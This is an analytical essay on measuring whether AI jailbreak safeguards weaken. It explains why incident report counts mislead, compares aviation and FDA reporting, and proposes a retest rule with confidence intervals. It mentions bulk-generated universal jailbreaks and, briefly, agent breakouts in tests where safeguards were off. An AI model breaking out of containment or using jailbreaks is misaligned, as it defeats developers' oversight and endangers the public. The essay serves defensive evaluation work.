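Accumulated reports can't show by themselves whether a safeguard is weakening. The number of reports also depends on how often people attack, how often anyone notices a successful attack, and how often they report it, so it can rise while the safeguard gets stronger or fall while it gets weaker. Reports are much more useful for deciding what to test next.

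### Four factors behind one number

For one product over one period,

expected reports = attempts × success rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting.

The chance of detection is the share of successful attempts that somebody recognises as safeguard failures. The chance of reporting is the share of those that reach whoever is counting. Here is an invented example, with the last two factors multiplied together:

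| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 300,000 | × 3 |
| Success rate | 5% | 3% | × 0.6 |
| Successful attempts | 5,000 | 9,000 | × 1.8 |
| Successes detected and reported | 1% | 2% | × 2 |
| Expected reports | 50 | 180 | × 3.6 |

Reports rise 3.6-fold even though each attempt is 40% less likely to succeed. The public may still be worse off, because successful attempts rise from 5,000 to 9,000. The 3% success rate per attempt is the relevant measure of the safeguard, though a police force planning its workload would care about the 9,000 successful attempts.

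Reports can also fall while a safeguard weakens. Suppose attempts stay at 100,000 in year two and the success rate doubles to 10%, but most finders now sign confidentiality agreements, so only 0.4% of successes become public. The expected number of reports falls from 50 to 40.

Even the success rate can mislead, because it also rises when more attackers switch to the best known method.

Small counts also vary by chance. If the expected number is 50 and reports arrive independently, chance alone could easily produce a count anywhere from about 36 to 64. Real reports tend to cluster, for instance after a news story, so the range is wider.

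### What moves the count

Growth in use is usually the largest factor in rising report counts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. If nothing else had changed, reports about ChatGPT would have risen about sixfold.

A new law can create reports where there were none. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these filings with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on the news. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state received at least one collision report every month, while the database had no self-driving incidents in 54% of those months.

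Press attention can raise or lower the number of reported incidents. When AI is in the news, people report more incidents, but as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering each failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, lists both as biases in the AI Incident Database. Press attention can also make a loose claim look like a research finding. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal post on the database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article with "study finds" in the headline.

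Duplicates can make up most of a count of incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Counting the news reports attached to each incident is no better. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific submitter often supplied many of the reports for an incident. One such submitter described stopping when further articles added no new information or when they ran out of time.

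Jailbreaks pose a further counting problem because software can produce them in bulk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks from one project that combined simple public techniques. A database could reasonably record these as one report, one per technique or several hundred.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incident data that developers keep to themselves. A change in confidentiality terms can therefore look like a change in the safeguard. If a company lifted a ban on its bounty hunters publishing their findings, the number of public reports about its products would jump that month.

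It also matters that the databases define AI incidents differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that three of the incidents it cites may not qualify under some definitions, and recommends regular audits of the databases.

A few entries can account for most of the total if the analyst counts harms instead of events. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues' software found two harms from chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2024, and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters.

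Some reports don't concern a deployed safeguard. Three of the 12 matching entries for 2025 in the same search were safety tests in which researchers deliberately elicited bad answers. In some of the agent breakouts of summer 2026, the developers had switched safeguards off for a test. Those cases are important evidence about what the models will do and how well developers contain them, but they belong in a separate count because a safeguard that was switched off can't have weakened.

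### Attempts to find a trend

Several groups tried in 2026 to extract a trend from AI incident data, though none of them measured resistance to jailbreaks.

Abraham and colleagues had the best opportunity to check their results, because California's collision filings come close to a true count. They compared monthly counts of 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database with the state's monthly counts. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199. They also used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

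This comparison is a little unfair, because the database also covers incidents outside California and wasn't meant to record every minor collision. But people who use its counts to measure risk also treat it as a complete record.

The researchers also divided the database's incidents by the miles that self-driving cars had driven in California. The number of incidents was flat and the rate per mile fell, so they concluded that the incidents were explained by more driving rather than greater danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong would appear more than a quarter of the time.

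Reading the reports worked better than counting them. The text showed when Waymo and Cruise started driving in California and when Cruise stopped, which matched some of the main shifts in the official data. This is encouraging, but the people who read the reports already knew the history. A fairer test would give the same reports to people who didn't.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in use from growth in danger. Their main case was the chatbot one, and they estimated two numbers for the United States:

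| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

Bad conversations rose to about 1.7 times their earlier number while relevant conversations tripled, so the share of relevant conversations that were bad fell to a little over half its earlier level. This trend is classified as "mitigating", meaning more people were exposed but there was less harm per exposure. The label has a modeled probability of 58.6% after allowing for uncertainty in the four estimates.

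The paper's estimate of improvement comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests of successive models on deliberately difficult conversations, rather than from incident reports, and the paper applies those results to every company's chatbots. The share of bad answers in ordinary conversations was probably lower in both years than in these tests. The incident databases recorded more cases in 2025, despite the estimated improvement. The paper is therefore good evidence that incident counts can mislead, but it doesn't reliably measure how much safer chatbots became.

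The method fails for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare their attempts and "failed attacks go unreported". People who try to jailbreak a model don't declare their attempts either, and their failures also go unreported.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines several series into one index, including the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, and Anthropic's account bans. It describes a decline in the "usage-to-incidents ratio", which would literally mean that incidents grew faster than use. But its reasoning makes sense only if incidents fell relative to use. It argues that the true fall must be even larger, because changes in detection and reporting have inflated the recent numbers.

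This argument is not sound, because the biases don't all work in that direction. According to the paper, news coverage also misses a growing share of routine incidents, which would make the recent numbers too low. Bans are also an odd thing to include, because a company that hires more investigators will ban more accounts, and each ban may be a case where a safeguard worked.

### Corrections and what they leave out

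If companies published the number of attempts, others could calculate the rate of reports per attempt. This would correct for changes in the number of attempts, but not for changes in the share of successes that people detect or the share of those that they report. In the invented example, the rate rises by a fifth, from 50 reports per 100,000 attempts in year one to 60 per 100,000 in year two, even though the safeguard improves, because people detect and report a larger share of the successes.

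Companies also can't count attempts accurately, because they don't recognise every harmful request. They would have to agree on what an attempt is too, since fifty rewordings of one request could count as fifty attempts or one.

Tracking reports about a single product version avoids mistaking the effect of a new model for a trend, as long as the company doesn't change that version or its classifiers. Reports about an unchanged version can still rise because attackers have learned or because word of it has spread. Its users also change over time. Ordinary customers may move to the newest model, leaving a smaller group with a higher share of attackers.

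Removing duplicate reports is useful but can discard evidence. If twenty unconnected people report the same jailbreak, they have found one flaw, but their reports also show that the method has spread. A good database would keep separate counts of distinct jailbreaks and of the people who reported them.

The most ingenious correction estimates the cases that nobody reported. Epidemiologists call it capture–recapture. Suppose one source has 60 confirmed jailbreaks, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. The first source therefore caught 12 of the second's 40, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all jailbreaks, there are 60 / 0.30 = 200. The general formula is

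N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap. The sources have 88 different jailbreaks between them, so about 112 would be missing from both. Chance alone leaves a wide margin, from roughly 140 to 300 in total.

The formula assumes that jailbreaks in one source are no more or less likely than others to appear in the second. Suppose six of the 12 shared cases are in the second source only because its editors copied them from the first. Without those six, the second source has 34 cases and the overlap is 6, so the estimate becomes 60 × 34 / 6 = 340. Databases compiled from the same newspapers will have this problem, which makes the estimate too low.

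Confidentiality agreements make the estimate too high. A researcher who submits a jailbreak to a closed bounty programme can't also post it publicly, so the overlap between the two sources is artificially small. Outsiders usually couldn't calculate the estimate anyway, because they can't see the closed list. Jailbreaks that criminals keep to themselves have no chance of appearing in either source, and measuring the overlap can't correct for that.

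The method also needs sources that catch a sizable share of cases. The invented example had 5,000 successes in year one. Two independent sources that each caught 1% of them would have about 50 cases each and would share, on average, half a case.

Even if the estimate of 200 successful jailbreaks were exact, analysts would need the number of attempts to calculate the share that succeed.

### What aviation and medicine do with their reports

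Aviation has collected voluntary reports for much longer. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, taking confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. People who report their own unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, funds the system but advises against using its reports to infer distributions or trends in general. Some people have never heard of the system, some groups are more eager to report than others, and most reports are never investigated.

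Report totals can change without a matching change in safety. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. That increase doesn't mean flying became 22 times more dangerous. Between 2019 and 2020, the yearly total fell by 39%. The briefing gives no reason for the drop, but far fewer planes flew during the pandemic.

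The FAA nevertheless considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards, because specialists read them. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and combine reports of the same event into one record. When a report describes a dangerous situation, they send an alert to an organisation that can act on it. They had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports.

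One alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. Another was about ramp procedures at Charlotte, where it turned out a controller had given the wrong instructions. Nobody needed to know how often either problem occurred. NASA doesn't verify the reports itself, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and leaves investigation to the authorities that receive them.

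NASA also tried to measure rates directly by surveying pilots about events they had experienced. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports on a review that advised against using the results for rates or trends. One reason, shown in figures from the National Academies, is that 11 pilots accounted for 338 of the 350 occurrences of one type of event, often giving suspiciously round numbers such as 90, 70 and 30. A survey asking jailbreakers how often they succeed could easily have the same problem.

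The FDA, the US drug regulator, has handled about six million reports a year of side effects and other problems with the products it oversees. In March 2026 it began moving them into a single database. Its warnings about that database would apply almost word for word to a collection of jailbreak reports. The database contains duplicates, nobody has verified the contents, and FDA staff say the reports can't establish how often an event occurs. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* attributes increases in the total number of reports mostly to better reporting. Its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page rules out using medical device reports by themselves to "evaluate a change in event rates over time".

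Its staff search the reports for signals anyway. A common technique in drug safety is to compare proportions instead of totals. For example, 30 of 150 jailbreak reports about one chatbot (20%) might involve very long conversations, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about other chatbots (5%). The ratio of 4 suggests that this chatbot may have a weakness in long conversations. A general rise in the chatbot's use wouldn't produce the ratio, because reports involving long and shorter conversations would both increase. But a single news story about long conversations with that chatbot could, so the ratio is only a reason to look further.

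Every quarter, the FDA publishes a list of drugs with potential signals of serious risk. It stresses on its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* page that a listed drug is under evaluation and may not have the risk. The evaluation can end with no action, a new label, restrictions, withdrawal from the market or a search for more data. The drug stays on the list until the agency or the manufacturer acts, or the agency decides that no action is necessary.

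### An alarm, a retest and a rule

A similar sequence would work for AI safeguards. Reports of possible weakening would prompt a controlled retest, and a rule published in advance would determine whether weakening was established. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incident reports doesn't by itself reduce risk, and that finding patterns across many incidents requires a common way of classifying them.

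The organisation running the system would first write down its question, which forces it to decide what counts before it sees the reports. In Mengesha and colleagues' template, the question is how many harmful events occur in a given time among certain subjects exposed to a certain hazard. For a safeguard, the organisation might ask how many requests for working ransomware sent to version X of a chatbot get usable code in each quarter.

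The alarm should be easy to trigger, because a false alarm only leads to a retest. A single attested report of a universal jailbreak would be enough, as would an unusual proportion of one type of attack or several unconnected people reporting the same method. The system could still be working well if nine in ten alarms were false. The regular tests would also have to continue, since a lack of reports might only mean that people have stopped reporting.

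The retest has to include the version that the report was about. A developer should repair a serious jailbreak as soon as it can reproduce it, without waiting for anyone to settle whether safeguards have weakened. But the repair can destroy the evidence, so the developer should keep a private copy of the unrepaired system, including its classifiers and settings, and a copy of the system as it was at launch.

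Testers would then run the reported attack and a fixed set of older attacks on both copies, and have the same judge score the results. Comparing the results would show whether the product has changed. Testers would need to check separately whether attackers have learned or the stakes have shifted.

Here is one possible rule for product change. Weakening is established if the 95% confidence interval for the rise in the success rate of the fixed attacks lies entirely above one percentage point. Material weakening is ruled out if the interval lies entirely below one point. Anything else is undecided. Suppose the testers send 3,000 independent prompts to each copy, and 60 (2%) succeed on the launch copy:

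| Successes on the later copy | Rise in percentage points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) | Weakening established |
| 84 | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.6) | Undecided |
| 63 | 0.1 (−0.6 to 0.8) | Material weakening ruled out |

In the middle row, the success rate has probably risen, but perhaps by too little to matter, so the testers would send more prompts. The rule is fairly strict: if the true rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, a retest of this size would establish the increase only about six times in ten. The rest of the time, the result would nearly always be undecided.

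A margin of one point is arbitrary. It might be sensible for ransomware, but a much smaller rise could be unacceptable for help with a biological weapon, and detecting it would take many more prompts. The margin should be set before the test, and not by the developer alone. If a test establishes that safeguards have weakened, a second team should repeat it with its own judge, because the interval accounts for chance but not for a judge's mistakes.

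The rule for detecting attacker learning needs to measure effort. For example, the organisation might conclude that attackers have learned if two new teams, using only public knowledge, each break the launch copy in less than half the time comparable teams needed at launch. This rule would be less reliable than the first because two teams are a small sample and people differ greatly in skill.

In the invented example at the start, the jump from 50 reports to 180 would rightly have raised an alarm. If the retest used the same mix of attacks on both years' versions, it would find about 150 successes in 3,000 prompts on the first and about 90 on the second, indicating that the safeguard had improved.

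In the Claude Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's report raised concerns about the safeguards and CAISI retested them, but there was no published rule for what would count as a failure. CAISI compared the safeguards before and after a repair, which couldn't show whether the original ones had weakened since launch.
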